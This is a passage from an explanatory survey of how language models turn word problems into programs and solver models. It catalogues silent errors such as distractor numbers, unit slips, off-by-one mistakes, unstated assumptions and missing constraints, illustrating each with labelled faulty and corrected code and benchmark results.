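*DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added such distractors to two sets of Bangla word problems, producing 3,685 new problems with an average of 2.7 distractors each. The distractors gave another person's quantities, gave an irrelevant property of the same objects, or described an event that someone cancelled or reversed, and none of them changed the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote programs that ran 95% of the time on one set and 96% on the other, but only 56.0% and 49.6% gave the right answer, so between 39% and 47% of its programs were silent failures.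 When the model reasoned in prose instead, it answered 64.9% and 63.2% of the problems correctly.

Al Nazi and colleagues argue that ordinary code gives the model no place to mark a number as irrelevant. They may be right, but they did not report GPT-4.1's program scores without distractors, so part of the gap could come from writing code for Bangla problems rather than from the distractors. Distractors do hurt prose reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, fell from 88.0% to 70.5% on the first set and from 81.1% to 66.9% on the second. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports a drop of about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 with only two distractors.

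*Lost in the Noise* (2026) studies the mechanism by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes the next. A small Qwen model put far more attention on the distractors when it answered arithmetic problems wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the extra numbers causing the errors, but attention to them could also rise because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

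Making the model decide whether each number is relevant helps somewhat. In Al Nazi and colleagues' method, the model writes a graph of quantities and operations and marks each item as relevant or as a distractor, and an interpreter runs only the relevant part. With this format, GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% and 65.2%. They also trained two Gemma models with and without the marks to isolate their effect. On the second set, the marks added 2.9 points for the smaller model and 5.0 for the larger one when the problems had distractors, and almost nothing when they didn't. In Python, the nearest equivalent is to list every number in the problem at the top of the program and write "not used" beside those the calculation leaves out.

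### The same problem in other words

A model may also misread a problem because of its phrasing. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took the questions that five small open models had got wrong when answering in prose. For each, they found a grammatically similar question that the model had answered correctly, and had a language model rewrite the failed question in that form. On GSM8K this raised accuracy by 4.3 points for the best model, from 84.5% to 88.9%, and by 11.7 points for the weakest. With the new wording, the models correctly answered between an eighth and a third of the questions they had failed.

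These gains are probably overstated. Only failed questions were reworded, so scores could rise but not fall, and the model that reworded them may have done some of the interpreting. Williamson and colleagues also found that failed GSM8K questions were grammatically more complex. But their complexity score mostly counts nouns, verbs and numbers, so the result may only mean that models fail more often on longer questions. Rewording still has a modest use in program writing. If a program written from a plainer version of the problem gives a different answer, at least one of the answers is wrong.

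### Units and scale

As with `dose_ml`, a unit survives in an ordinary Python program only in a name or a comment, if it survives at all.

Time is awkward because it doesn't run in tens. One of Chen and colleagues' sample problems has two trains meeting 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. It is tempting to read this as two hours and five minutes:

```python
hours = 2.05
minutes = 5                            # faulty: they meet at 1:05 pm
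minutes = round((hours - 2) * 60)      # 3: they meet at 1:03 pm
```

Chen and colleagues had the program return 2.05 and the language model finish the problem in prose, so the model again does the conversion without an interpreter.

Slips in scale are usually larger. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) shows a small model that had to report a Chinese company's accounts in units of 10,000 yuan. Its working capital came out ten times too small, as if it had divided by the wrong power of ten:

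```python
working_capital = -193_681_600         # yuan
in_10k = working_capital / 100_000     # faulty: -1936.82
in_10k = working_capital / 10_000      # -19368.16
```

The model labelled the wrong figure `Working_Capital_10k`. The name stated the right unit and the number beside it was in another.

Percentages have the same problem, because 4.5% is 4.5 in the text but 0.045 in a multiplication:

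```python
interest = 2_000 * 4.5          # faulty: 9000
interest = 2_000 * 4.5 / 100    # 90
```

*FinMTM* also found models mixing up percentages and basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

An answer that is wrong by a factor of 100 or 1,000 is fairly easy to notice if someone has a rough idea of the right size. Sums hide such mistakes better. Suppose one table gives sales in thousands of dollars and another in millions:

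```python
total = 4_200 + 3.1                       # faulty: 4203.1
total = 4_200 * 1_000 + 3.1 * 1_000_000   # 7300000.0
```

The faulty total is only slightly larger than the first figure, although the second table should have contributed over two-fifths of the correct total. But a shared mistake in scale cancels out in a ratio. A growth rate is the same whether both years are in thousands or in millions, so a program with the wrong scale can still return the right answer.

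Converting each quantity once, where it enters the program, and giving the conversion factor its own line exposes most of these errors. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning, and the problem asks how many dozen eggs she eats in four weeks. A prose reasoning chain calculated 84 eggs but didn't convert the total to dozens. Their program contained the line `eggs_in_dozen = 12`, divided by it, and returned 7.

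Evidence on how often current models make unit errors is patchy. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations, put between 1.5% and 6% of each model's cases in a category for units and precision. Some benchmarks can't count such errors. Tang and colleagues point out that FinanceMath, an earlier test, ignored units and signs when marking answers, so it could accept a loss when the correct answer was a profit of the same size.

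### Boundaries and rounding

Python's `range(3, 17)` starts at 3 and stops at 16. The convention is convenient for programmers, but it clashes with everyday phrases such as "from 3 March through 17 March":

```python
days = len(range(3, 17))         # faulty: 14
days = len(range(3, 17 + 1))     # 15
```

Python's date library has the same trap. It knows the length of every month and handles leap years, but subtracting one date from another gives the distance between them, which is one less than the number of days the clinic is open:

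```python
from datetime import date
gap = date(2026, 3, 17) - date(2026, 3, 3)
days = gap.days                  # faulty: 14
days = gap.days + 1              # 15
```

Fourteen would be right for a hotel bill, which counts nights. Programmers call this a fence-post error, after the fence that is 100 metres long with a post every 10 metres:

```python
posts = 100 // 10                # faulty: 10, the number of gaps
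posts = 100 // 10 + 1            # 11
```

The result is wrong by one item, which is hard to notice in a large total. Printing the first and last items along with the count makes the mistake easier to catch. For example, if the program prints "3 to 16 March", the reader can see that it left out the 17th.

Expressions that need no counting also help. Gao and colleagues compared prose and programs on 20 questions about objects in a row. In prose, the model had to call the right-most object "the fifth item" or "the third item", depending on how many there were, and it often had low confidence in those words. In code, it wrote `objects[-1]`, Python's expression for the last item in a row of any length.

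Models can also get the boundaries in comparisons and loops wrong. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) located the faults in 557 wrong solutions that six models from 2022 and 2023 wrote for short programming tasks. Most of the solutions ran. Where the task needed `n >= 8`, one solution tested for `n <= 8` and another for `n >= 4`. A third started a loop at the second element of a list instead of the first. Nineteen wrong solutions passed every test that came with their task. One of these converted numbers to another base and worked for every positive number, but returned nothing for zero.

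Those models are old, and good counts of off-by-one errors in newer ones are hard to find. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors from seven models in four programming languages and repeatedly found missing boundary checks. But it covered only code that failed to compile or crashed. It left wrong outputs for later work, and those are normally the only sign of an off-by-one error in a word problem.

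The right direction to round a number depends on what it counts. The clinic must round its vials up and its doses per vial down. Other quantities should not be rounded at all. In a *FinChain* problem with 175.5 credits worth $2.03 each, GPT-5-mini cut the credits to 175 and got $355.25 instead of about $356.27.

Even correct rounding can fail, because Python stores most decimal fractions only approximately. How many 0.1 mL doses are there in 0.3 mL?

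```python
doses = math.floor(0.3 / 0.1)    # faulty: 2
doses = 300 // 100               # 3, in microlitres
```

Python evaluates 0.3 / 0.1 as 2.9999999999999996, which rounds down to 2 instead of 3. Working in whole numbers of the smallest unit avoids the problem.

### Which habits would have caught the vial faults

The table applies five writing habits to the faulty vial programs. A "yes" means the habit would stop the program or make the mistake easy for a reader to see.

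| Habit | 10 mL read as 10 doses | Dose of 0.15 mL | End date lost | Leftovers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | No | No | No | No |
| Quoting the source phrase | Yes | Only if the conversion has its own line | Yes | Only if every sentence needs a quote |
| Looking for unused quantities | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unit-carrying types | Yes, if the 10 keeps its unit | Yes | No | No |
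| Range assertions | Yes | Only if the writer knows a typical dose | Yes | Only if the writer remembers the rule |

**Descriptive names** don't expose errors by themselves, since all four faulty programs have them, but they do help the model write the program. Gao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by changing the names in the sample programs that the model imitates. The model scored 71.8% with descriptive names and 59.0% with single letters, compared with 63.1% for prose. When they kept the single letters but described each one in a comment, it scored 69.0%. So including the descriptions matters more than whether they are in the names or in comments.

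Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop on GSM8K, but much smaller drops on SVAMP, which has simpler word problems (85.2% to 83.8%), and on FinQA (64.5% to 61.6%). They suggest that names matter more when a problem has more variables to tell apart. Names can also mislead, as `Working_Capital_10k` did. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) mentions programs in which Codex chose the wrong algorithm because of what an identifier suggested.

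**Quoting the source phrase** puts the problem's own words next to each value:

```python
doses_per_vial = 10      # "drawn from 10 mL vials"
days = 17 - 3            # "from 3 March through 17 March"
```

A reader can now see that the first line turns millilitres into doses, and that the second doesn't account for the word "through". Lyu and colleagues built this kind of quoting into their method, with a "support" note for each sub-question. Removing the notes hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K, so quoting seems to help whoever checks the program more than it helps the model. Even for the checker, the notes aren't always reliable. In the program for the problem about Martin's breakfast, one note correctly quoted "he'll lose 1.25 pounds/week", but the code treated the loss as a gain. The note for the line that set the number of weeks to 5 cited the fact that a week has seven days.

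Software can check that a quoted phrase occurs in the source and contains the right number, as long as it looks in the original document. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) altered one figure in the evidence that a model used to answer questions about company filings. Comparing the answers with the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while comparing them with the original passage caught 77%. For a reasoning model, the figures were 68% and 90%. These are upper bounds, because the researchers gave the checker the right passage. Asking the model several times was no substitute, because its answers agreed with each other about as often as before even though its accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

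**Looking for unused quantities** takes little effort and catches two of the four faults. The program that reads 10 mL as ten doses never uses `dose_ml` to compute the answer, and the one that pools leftovers never uses `doses_per_vial`. An unused number may be a distractor, but it may also be a fact that the model failed to apply, so each one needs an explanation. Common code-checking tools can list unused variables if the program is inside a function.

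**Unit-carrying types** store the unit with the number. With Pint, a Python library for this purpose, the conversion from microlitres no longer depends on the model:

```python
from pint import UnitRegistry
u = UnitRegistry()
dose, vial = 1500 * u.microliter, 10 * u.milliliter
ratio = (vial / dose).to("dimensionless").magnitude   # about 6.67
```

Pint supplies the conversion factor of 1,000, so the model can't mistype it as 10,000. If the model wrote `10 * u.milliliter` for the number of doses per vial, dividing the injections by it would leave a unit of "per millilitre", and converting that to a plain number of vials would raise an error. But if the model wrote a bare 10, Pint would accept it. Pint also would not detect 14 days in place of 15, or pooled leftovers, since dividing millilitres by millilitres is valid. None of the audits above tested such a library, and whether models write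 better programs with one is an open question.

**Range assertions** state what must be true of a value and stop the program when it isn't:

```python
assert doses_per_vial * dose_ml <= 10          # ten doses need 15 mL
assert 3 + days - 1 == 17                      # 14 days end on the 16th
assert vials * doses_per_vial >= injections    # 27 vials give 162 doses
```

The first line catches the misread vial, the second catches the lost day, and the third catches the pooled leftovers. The slipped decimal passes all three, because 66 doses of 0.15 mL do fit in a 10 mL vial. Catching it requires a limit from outside the problem, such as a smallest plausible dose. Simple limits can also miss errors. Requiring an interest rate to lie between 0 and 1 rejects 4.5 but accepts 0.5 for half a percent, which should be 0.005.

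An assertion also tends to repeat its writer's misunderstanding. A model that counts the days as 17 − 3 may well write `assert 3 + days == 17`, which passes. A model that has overlooked the rule about leftovers is unlikely to write the third line.

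## Supplying the assumptions a problem leaves unstated

A translation can also be wrong when the model has read every word correctly, because most problems leave something out. Suppose the vial problem did not include the sentence that forbids combining leftovers. Both of these lines would then fit the text:

```python
vials = math.ceil(injections * dose_ml / 10)      # 27, leftovers pooled
vials = math.ceil(injections / doses_per_vial)    # 30, leftovers discarded
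```

The original problem prohibited pooling leftovers, but this version can reasonably be read as either allowing or prohibiting it. Someone answering in prose can write that the clinic needs 27 to 30 vials, depending on how staff handle leftovers, or can mention "a little waste" without settling whether leftovers are pooled. Because a line of code has one exact meaning, a program covers both readings only if the model identifies both. Otherwise, the program uses whichever reading the model's first formula encodes and outputs a single number with no caveat.

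### Small choices in ordinary problems

Dana invests $1,000 at 5% for ten years. How much does she have at the end?

```python
1000 * (1 + 0.05 * 10)           # 1500.00, simple interest
1000 * 1.05 ** 10                # 1628.89, compounded yearly
1000 * (1 + 0.05 / 12) ** 120    # 1647.01, compounded monthly
```

The first two lines give the same result over one year, so testing the program on a one-year loan would not show which line the model had chosen.

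In probability problems, the unstated assumption is usually whether a drawn item is put back. With five red and five blue balls in a bag, the chance of drawing two reds is 25% if the first ball is put back and 22.2% if it isn't. In Python, simulations of the two cases can differ by only a function name, because `random.choices` draws with replacement and `random.sample` draws without it.

When a problem leaves a definition unstated, a model sometimes settles it by choosing a library, even if it chose the library only for convenience. For example, there are two common definitions of standard deviation, one dividing by *n* and the other by *n* − 1. By default, NumPy uses the first and pandas, another popular Python library, uses the second. For the numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, NumPy returns 2.0 and pandas returns 2.14.

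Finance has many such conventions. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed conditions from exam-style questions and sorted those conditions into four types: the economic background, such as the interest-rate regime; the rule that links inputs to outputs, such as a valuation model or a depreciation method; the limits set by contracts; and the applicable accounting standard. A program that calculates depreciation, for example, has to use a particular method. For a $10,000 machine with a five-year life, first-year depreciation is $2,000 under the straight-line method and $4,000 under the double-declining-balance method.

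*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes such gaps from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has several readings, while an underspecified one has a clear meaning but omits a fact needed to answer it. The paper argues that ambiguity is easier to detect because the request itself contains the competing readings. The shortened vial problem is underspecified, and nothing in its wording draws attention to the leftovers.

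### Common sense

Many gaps in a problem can be sensibly filled in only one way, and writers leave them because every reader will fill them that way. Davis (2024), in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people rarely notice the knowledge they use to do this because it is so obvious to them. In one example, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she then gives him half of her pennies. The problem asks how many cents George has now.

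```python
george = 92 - 31 + 4 // 2          # faulty: 63
george = 92 - 31 + (4 + 6) // 2    # 66
```

The faulty line leaves out the six pennies that Harriet has just received. To include them, the model must infer that George can make 31 cents only from a quarter and six pennies, and use the background knowledge that a coin given away then belongs to the recipient.

Another of Davis's problems is to find the height of the water in a cylinder 8 cm across after someone pours in 200 cubic centimetres of water and then sets a 4 cm stone cube on the bottom.

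```python
area = math.pi * 4 ** 2
height = (200 + 4 ** 3) / area     # 5.25 cm
```

This is correct because the water covers the cube. With only 100 cubic centimetres of water, the same formula gives 3.26 cm, but the top of the cube would stick out of the water and the true height would be 100 / (area − 16), or 2.92 cm.

Davis objects to programs on similar grounds. The model writes the code before anything runs, so the code may have to handle every possible input, including cases far harder than the one at hand. Anyone can easily tell that a small object of complicated shape fits through a large round hole, but a program that also handles tight fits may be extremely hard to write. His objection assumes that the model ignores the numbers while writing. A model can first work out which case applies, running a short test if necessary. The program it then writes relies on an assumption, as the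 water formula does, and fails silently when someone reuses it with different numbers.

In December 2023, Davis judged that no AI system could reliably solve problems like these two. Newer models almost certainly can, although published retests are hard to find. These models have more trouble when sensible people would supply different missing assumptions.

### Answering a more familiar question

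Models also tend to answer a more common question that resembles the one asked. "Program Synthesis with Large Language Models," the 2021 paper that introduced a set of short Python tasks called MBPP, describes this error. One task was to find the largest number that a list of digits can form, and the model's program returned the largest digit.

```python
digits = [3, 9, 1]
max(digits)                                             # faulty: 9
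int("".join(map(str, sorted(digits, reverse=True))))    # 931
```

In another task, the model had to compute a "maximum difference" but computed a maximum instead. Programs that find the largest item in a list are very common on the web, which probably explains both mistakes.

Davis gives an example in which the substitution doesn't affect the answer. Asked to find a derivative using the definition of a derivative, OpenAI's Codex called a library function that differentiates by rule. Checking only the result would miss this, but a teacher who had set the exercise would reject the solution. Models that write input for solvers similarly tend to recall a textbook template.

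Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested newer models on MBPP and two other sets of programming tasks. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind on every attempt, while the tests expected the largest whole number. Unlike the 2021 model, which had contradicted a clear request, Claude was given an unclear one and took the ordinary reading, as many programmers would have done.

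Richter and Papadakis had each of three models write ten programs per task and ran them on the same inputs. They counted the tasks on which all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. With the original MBPP descriptions, this happened on 10% to 16% of tasks, depending on the model. With descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, it happened on 23% to 55%. The intended task was impossible to recover from some of those descriptions, so the wrong answers aren't always the model's fault. But comparing the ten programs often didn't reveal that the description could be read another way.

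Ten attempts are also weak evidence that a model would never choose another reading. If it would choose some other reading with probability *q*, the chance that none of ten programs uses it is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *q* is 0.26. Keeping that chance at 5% when *q* is 0.01 takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per task.

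### Choosing which quantity to estimate

Questions in data analysis often don't specify what to calculate. Suppose that average sales rose from 10 to 17 in shops that introduced a loyalty card, and from 9 to 12 in shops that didn't. The usual estimate of the card's effect is the difference between the two increases, 7 − 3 = 4. The standard regression for this comparison also gives a 1, for the initial gap between the two groups, and a 3, for the general rise in sales. Both are calculated correctly, but neither measures the card's effect.

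*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 made-up research scenarios, each with a research question, a description of the data and a preview of the dataset. Each model had one attempt per scenario to write a program in R, a statistical language. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran. The researchers counted a program as correct if its estimate was within 50% of the estimate their own method gave on the same data. By that standard, 66 of the 426 (15.5%, 95% confidence interval 12.1% to 19.2%) were wrong.

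| Model | Programs that ran | Ran but wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (moonshot-v1) | 45 | 35 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 16 | 21% |
| o3 | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 6 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 1 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 0 | 0% |

Kimi produced more than half of the errors, and without it the error rate falls to 8%. However, the tolerance is generous, since an estimate of 1.4 passes when the reference is 1.0. With a tolerance of 10%, the overall error rate rises to 27%. All seven models are also at least a generation old.

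The researchers used a set of rules to sort the 66 failures. The largest group, 26 programs, reported the wrong coefficient, as if the shop analysis had returned the 1 or the 3. Fifteen never reported the effect, and 11 used the wrong time window or scale. Five mixed up the stages of a two-stage method, three mishandled a comparison around a cutoff, and six fit no category.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring unstated assumptions. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies and committed to a design before seeing any data. Language-model agents, working under the researchers' rulings, then compared these designs with reference designs. At first, 23 of 187 designs had no serious mismatch. That rose to 140 after the researchers stopped scoring one field on statistical conventions and removed 318 mismatches on points that the descriptions had left open. So in most of the apparent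 failures, the model and the reference had chosen different conventions, and the description did not settle which was right.

When the models wrote code from their own designs, 15.0% of runs recovered both the estimate and its standard error. Supplying the missing choices, by giving the models the reference design and its conventions, raised this to 51.5%. In the 66 cases where both versions ran, the share rose from 35.9% to 98.5%, so most of the remaining failures seem to be programs that didn't run. Some of the improvement may be specific to Claude models, because related Claude agents built the references. Without the two Claude models, the figures are 9.3% and 39.4%. The other models gained nothing on the two newest studies, which are the only ones with every convention fixed in advance.

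### Working from a client's description

Commercial problems, unlike the causal scenarios, may not start from a definite question. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 31 tasks from paid operations research projects worth $3.68 million in total. Operations research uses mathematical models to plan things like deliveries and staffing. Eleven models received the client's original materials, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client who knew the business but did not help with the modelling. A hidden checker then tested whether each plan met every requirement.

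Grok 4.6 met the requirements most often, in 88.4% of runs, and Tencent's Hy3 least often, in 45.2%. Plans that met the requirements averaged 97% to 101% of the quality of the human experts' plans, depending on the model, although each model's average covers a different set of plans. The models could find good plans, but they often solved a problem that differed from the client's.

Experts traced the errors in a selection of runs to their origin. Errors in the objective (what the plan should maximize or minimize) and the information structure (what the planner knows when making each decision) together made up 69.0% of the errors for Grok 4.6 and 70.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. For example, a program that uses Tuesday's sales to set Monday's purchases gets the information structure wrong, and will probably report misleadingly good results. For Claude Opus 5, the largest category was fixed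 constraints, at 42.7%. Implementation errors were the largest category only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, at about a third of each model's errors.

These are shares of errors, not error rates. Grok 4.6 failed least often, so its 69% is a large share of what is probably a small total. The categories also don't separate requirements the client never mentioned from those the model misread.

### Ask, assume, compute several answers or decline

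Whoever writes the program has four honest options when the text leaves a point open. The vial problem shows how they compare. Besides pooling leftovers, staff might or might not keep opened vials overnight, which the original problem doesn't settle either. A short function can cover all four combinations:

```python
def vials(per_day, pool, keep_overnight):
    batches, n = (1, per_day * 15) if keep_overnight else (15, per_day)
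    return batches * math.ceil(n * 1.5 / 10 if pool else n / 6)
```

| Leftovers pooled | Opened vials kept overnight | 12 injections a day | 13 injections a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 30 |
| No | Yes | 30 | 33 |
| No | No | 30 | 45 |

**Computing the answer under several assumptions** shows whether the missing fact changes it. At 12 injections a day, 30 vials are enough under every assumption, so nobody needs to ask the clinic. At 13 a day, the answers range from 30 to 45 vials, and a wrong guess could leave patients without injections or waste a third of the order. If the missing fact is a number, the program can return a formula instead of a table. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-question contest in which Olivia scores 29, but the problem doesn't say how many points each answer earns or loses. If a correct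 answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, she got (29 + 10*b*) / (*a* + *b*) right. This method works only for gaps the model has noticed, and each additional yes/no question doubles the number of combinations.

**Asking** is best when the answers differ widely and someone knows the missing fact. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes a system that collects possible questions about a programming task and checks whether the answers would change the program's behaviour. By that test, at 12 injections a day, the question about overnight storage is worth asking only if staff pool leftovers. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as the number of questions grows, while the burden on the user increases.

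Stating an assumption takes almost no effort and works well when there is one likely way to fill a gap in the problem. The assumption should appear beside the answer, as in "30 vials, if staff discard leftovers", because only people who open the code will see a comment in it.

**Declining** to answer makes sense when the missing information leaves almost nothing to calculate and there is nobody to ask. It protects the user from a false answer but is less useful than saying which fact is missing.

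### How often models ask

Models often guess the missing information without saying so. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* tested this with 274 problems that each lacked something essential. A response scored 0 for a silent guess, 25 for a stated assumption, 50 for declining, 75 for a conditional answer and 100 for asking. GPT-5 had the highest average, 20, and the other models scored between 4 and 12. A model that always stated its assumption would have scored 25. GPT-5's average means that between a fifth and four-fifths of its responses were silent guesses. Some of the gaps are debatable, though. One problem defines an operation for whole numbers below 10 and then applies it to 11, and many people would simply use the same definition.

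Training may encourage models to guess unstated assumptions. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model only on complete problems and rewarded correct answers, its score fell from 23 to 9. When they made about 30% of the training problems incomplete and gave the largest reward for asking about what was missing, the score rose to 52. The model trained this way had 91.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 93.9% for the one trained only on complete problems.

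Models can detect that a problem lacks a necessary value when the text offers nothing to use in its place. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a total in dollars in a problem that gave no prices. When the only addition to the question was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model used it without comment and answered $42.

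Models also don't always ask questions when they can contact a user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested models on office tasks that lacked necessary details, in a simulated company where they had a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, by which time either model could have done much of the work based on a guess.

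A model can decide when to ask for clarification by writing several programs and asking only if they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the model's 75.8% with the original descriptions. Depending on the set of altered tasks, the model produced a wrong program without asking a question in 11% to 50% of cases, because all its programs behaved the same way. The questions also tended to miss the main problem. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists.

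The kind of information models overlook may matter as much as how often they ask questions. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents had established before writing code with a list of what they needed to know. The agents were most reliable on the purpose and scope of a task. OpenAI's Codex agent covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data meant, the kind of knowledge needed to tell whether a column holds daily or cumulative sales.

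In *OR-License*, where the client was available throughout, each model asked 87% to 98% of its questions before writing any solver code. These early questions led to a confirmed fix 11% to 37% of the time. When Tencent's Hy4 preview asked questions after completing a plan, but before the plan had passed the model's own checks, about 71% led to a confirmed fix. There were few late questions, and they usually concern a specific fault, which makes a fix easier to confirm. Still, a finished plan can reveal a gap that nobody could see in the client's description, for example by giving a driver two shifts in a row.

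## Writing constraint, optimization and logic models

A language model can also leave the search for an answer to a solver. To plan a delivery route or a staff rota, the model describes which plans are acceptable and what makes one better than another, rather than the steps for finding a good one. The solver then looks for the best plan.

The description has three parts. The decision variables are the quantities the solver may choose. The constraints are conditions that every acceptable choice must meet, and the objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, write the general form as

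minimize *f*(**x**) subject to *gᵢ*(**x**) ≤ 0 and *hⱼ*(**x**) = 0

where **x** is the list of decision variables, *f* is the objective, and the *g*s and *h*s are the constraints. Some problems, such as filling in a sudoku, have no objective, and any solution that meets the constraints will do.

Suppose a clinic needs at least 52 doses of a vaccine. Its supplier sells packs of 20 for $90 and packs of 8 for $50, but has only two large packs left. What is the cheapest order? This program uses OR-Tools, a free Google library that includes a solver for whole-number problems called CP-SAT:

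```python
from ortools.sat.python import cp_model
m = cp_model.CpModel()
large = m.NewIntVar(0, 10, "large")        # decision variables
small = m.NewIntVar(0, 10, "small")
m.Add(20 * large + 8 * small >= 52)        # enough doses
m.Add(large <= 2)                          # the supplier's stock
m.Minimize(90 * large + 50 * small)        # objective
solver = cp_model.CpSolver()
status = solver.Solve(m)                   # OPTIMAL: 2 large, 2 small, $280
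```

The status `OPTIMAL` means that the solver has proved that no cheaper order meets the constraints in the program, but not that those constraints match the problem text. If the language model leaves out the line about stock, the solver reports `OPTIMAL` and returns three large packs for $270, which the supplier can't deliver. If the language model writes `== 52` instead of `>= 52`, the solver again reports `OPTIMAL` and returns one large pack and four small ones for $290, which is $10 more than necessary.

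### Solutions let in and shut out

The two mistakes have opposite effects on the set of allowed solutions. Omitting the stock limit is under-constraint, because the program allows every order the problem allows and some others. The cheapest order in a larger set can't cost more than the cheapest in a smaller one, so the reported cost is either right or too low. Requiring exactly 52 doses is over-constraint, because it rules out orders the problem allows, and the reported cost is either right or too high. A program that drops one rule and adds another can report a cost that is too low or too high.

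Whether a mistake shows depends on the numbers:

| Doses needed | Correct program | Stock limit missing | Exactly, not at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| 50 | $280 | $270 | No solution |
| 52 | $280 | $270 | $290 |
| 56 | $280 | $270 | $280 |

Under-constraint usually produces a plan that looks too good, and someone who knows the business may notice that it's impossible. Over-constraint is harder to notice because the plan works but costs more than it should. If the extra constraint rules out every solution, the solver reports that none exists, which at least prompts someone to look. But some problems have no solution even when modeled correctly. In one *ORGEval* case, the correct model and a faulty one are both infeasible, so comparing the solver's results can't tell them apart.

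When a problem has no objective, over-constraining it does no harm unless this removes every solution, since any remaining solution is acceptable. Under-constraining it is more dangerous, because the solver may return a solution that the missing rule should have excluded.

*OptArgus* (2026) describes cases where a language model includes a constraint in its mathematical formulation but omits it from the code. In an inventory problem, the constraint might be that today's stock equals yesterday's stock plus deliveries minus sales. Without it, nothing connects one day's stock to the next, so the solver can meet demand with goods that were never delivered.

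Other constraints are easy to miss because the text only implies them. Xiao and colleagues give the example of planning when to run power stations, with a cost each time a unit starts up. The model needs a variable *y* that equals 1 when a unit starts, and a rule that forces it to 1 whenever the unit is on now but was off an hour ago:

*y*ₜ ≥ *u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁

Here *u* is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Without the rule, the solver lowers the total cost by setting every *y* to 0, which makes all start-ups free. The start-up cost still appears in the objective, so someone skimming the program could think it is counted.

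Models often over-constrain a problem by taking a plausible shortcut. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, describe a model planning how to move medicines from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. The model allowed only direct shipments from surplus to shortage regions, reasoning that shipping between two surplus regions could only add cost. But if shipping a crate costs $10 from A to C, $3 from A to B and $4 from B to C, going through B saves $3 even when B already has a surplus. *AlphaOPT* (2025) reports a similar problem with "Big-M" constraints, which use a large constant to switch a limit on or off. Models sometimes add them to problems that have no limits to switch, which shrinks the set of solutions and can make the solver fail.

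A formalization can also give variables the wrong type. Zhang and colleagues found models that required whole numbers where the problem allowed fractions, which is another form of over-constraint. In the vaccine problem, the opposite mistake of allowing fractions where whole numbers are needed gives an order of two large packs and one and a half small ones, for $255.

Missing constraints are among the most common errors. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that they account for 37.3% of errors on NL4Opt, a set of fairly simple problems, and 20.0% on the harder Mamo ComplexLP. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) rank missing or incorrect constraints first, followed by wrong variable types, wrongly extracted numbers and wrong objectives. The order can differ for client work, since the objective and the information structure caused most of the errors of two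 strong models in OR-License. Peran and colleagues also cite a case in which a model found the exact optimum with only half of the required constraints.

### When "optimal" answers are wrong

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, measured how often programs give a wrong answer when the solver reports an optimal solution. The researchers gave 561 tasks to eleven general-purpose models, whose programs called Gurobi, a commercial solver. Of the 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the status `OPTIMAL`, and 338 of those (7.3%) gave the wrong objective value. The researchers also tested five smaller models with extra training in optimization. Only 458 of the smaller models' programs ended with `OPTIMAL`, and 166 of those (36.2%) were wrong.

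| Model | Reported optimal | Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 522 | 10 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 470 | 23 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 | 36 | 7.5% |
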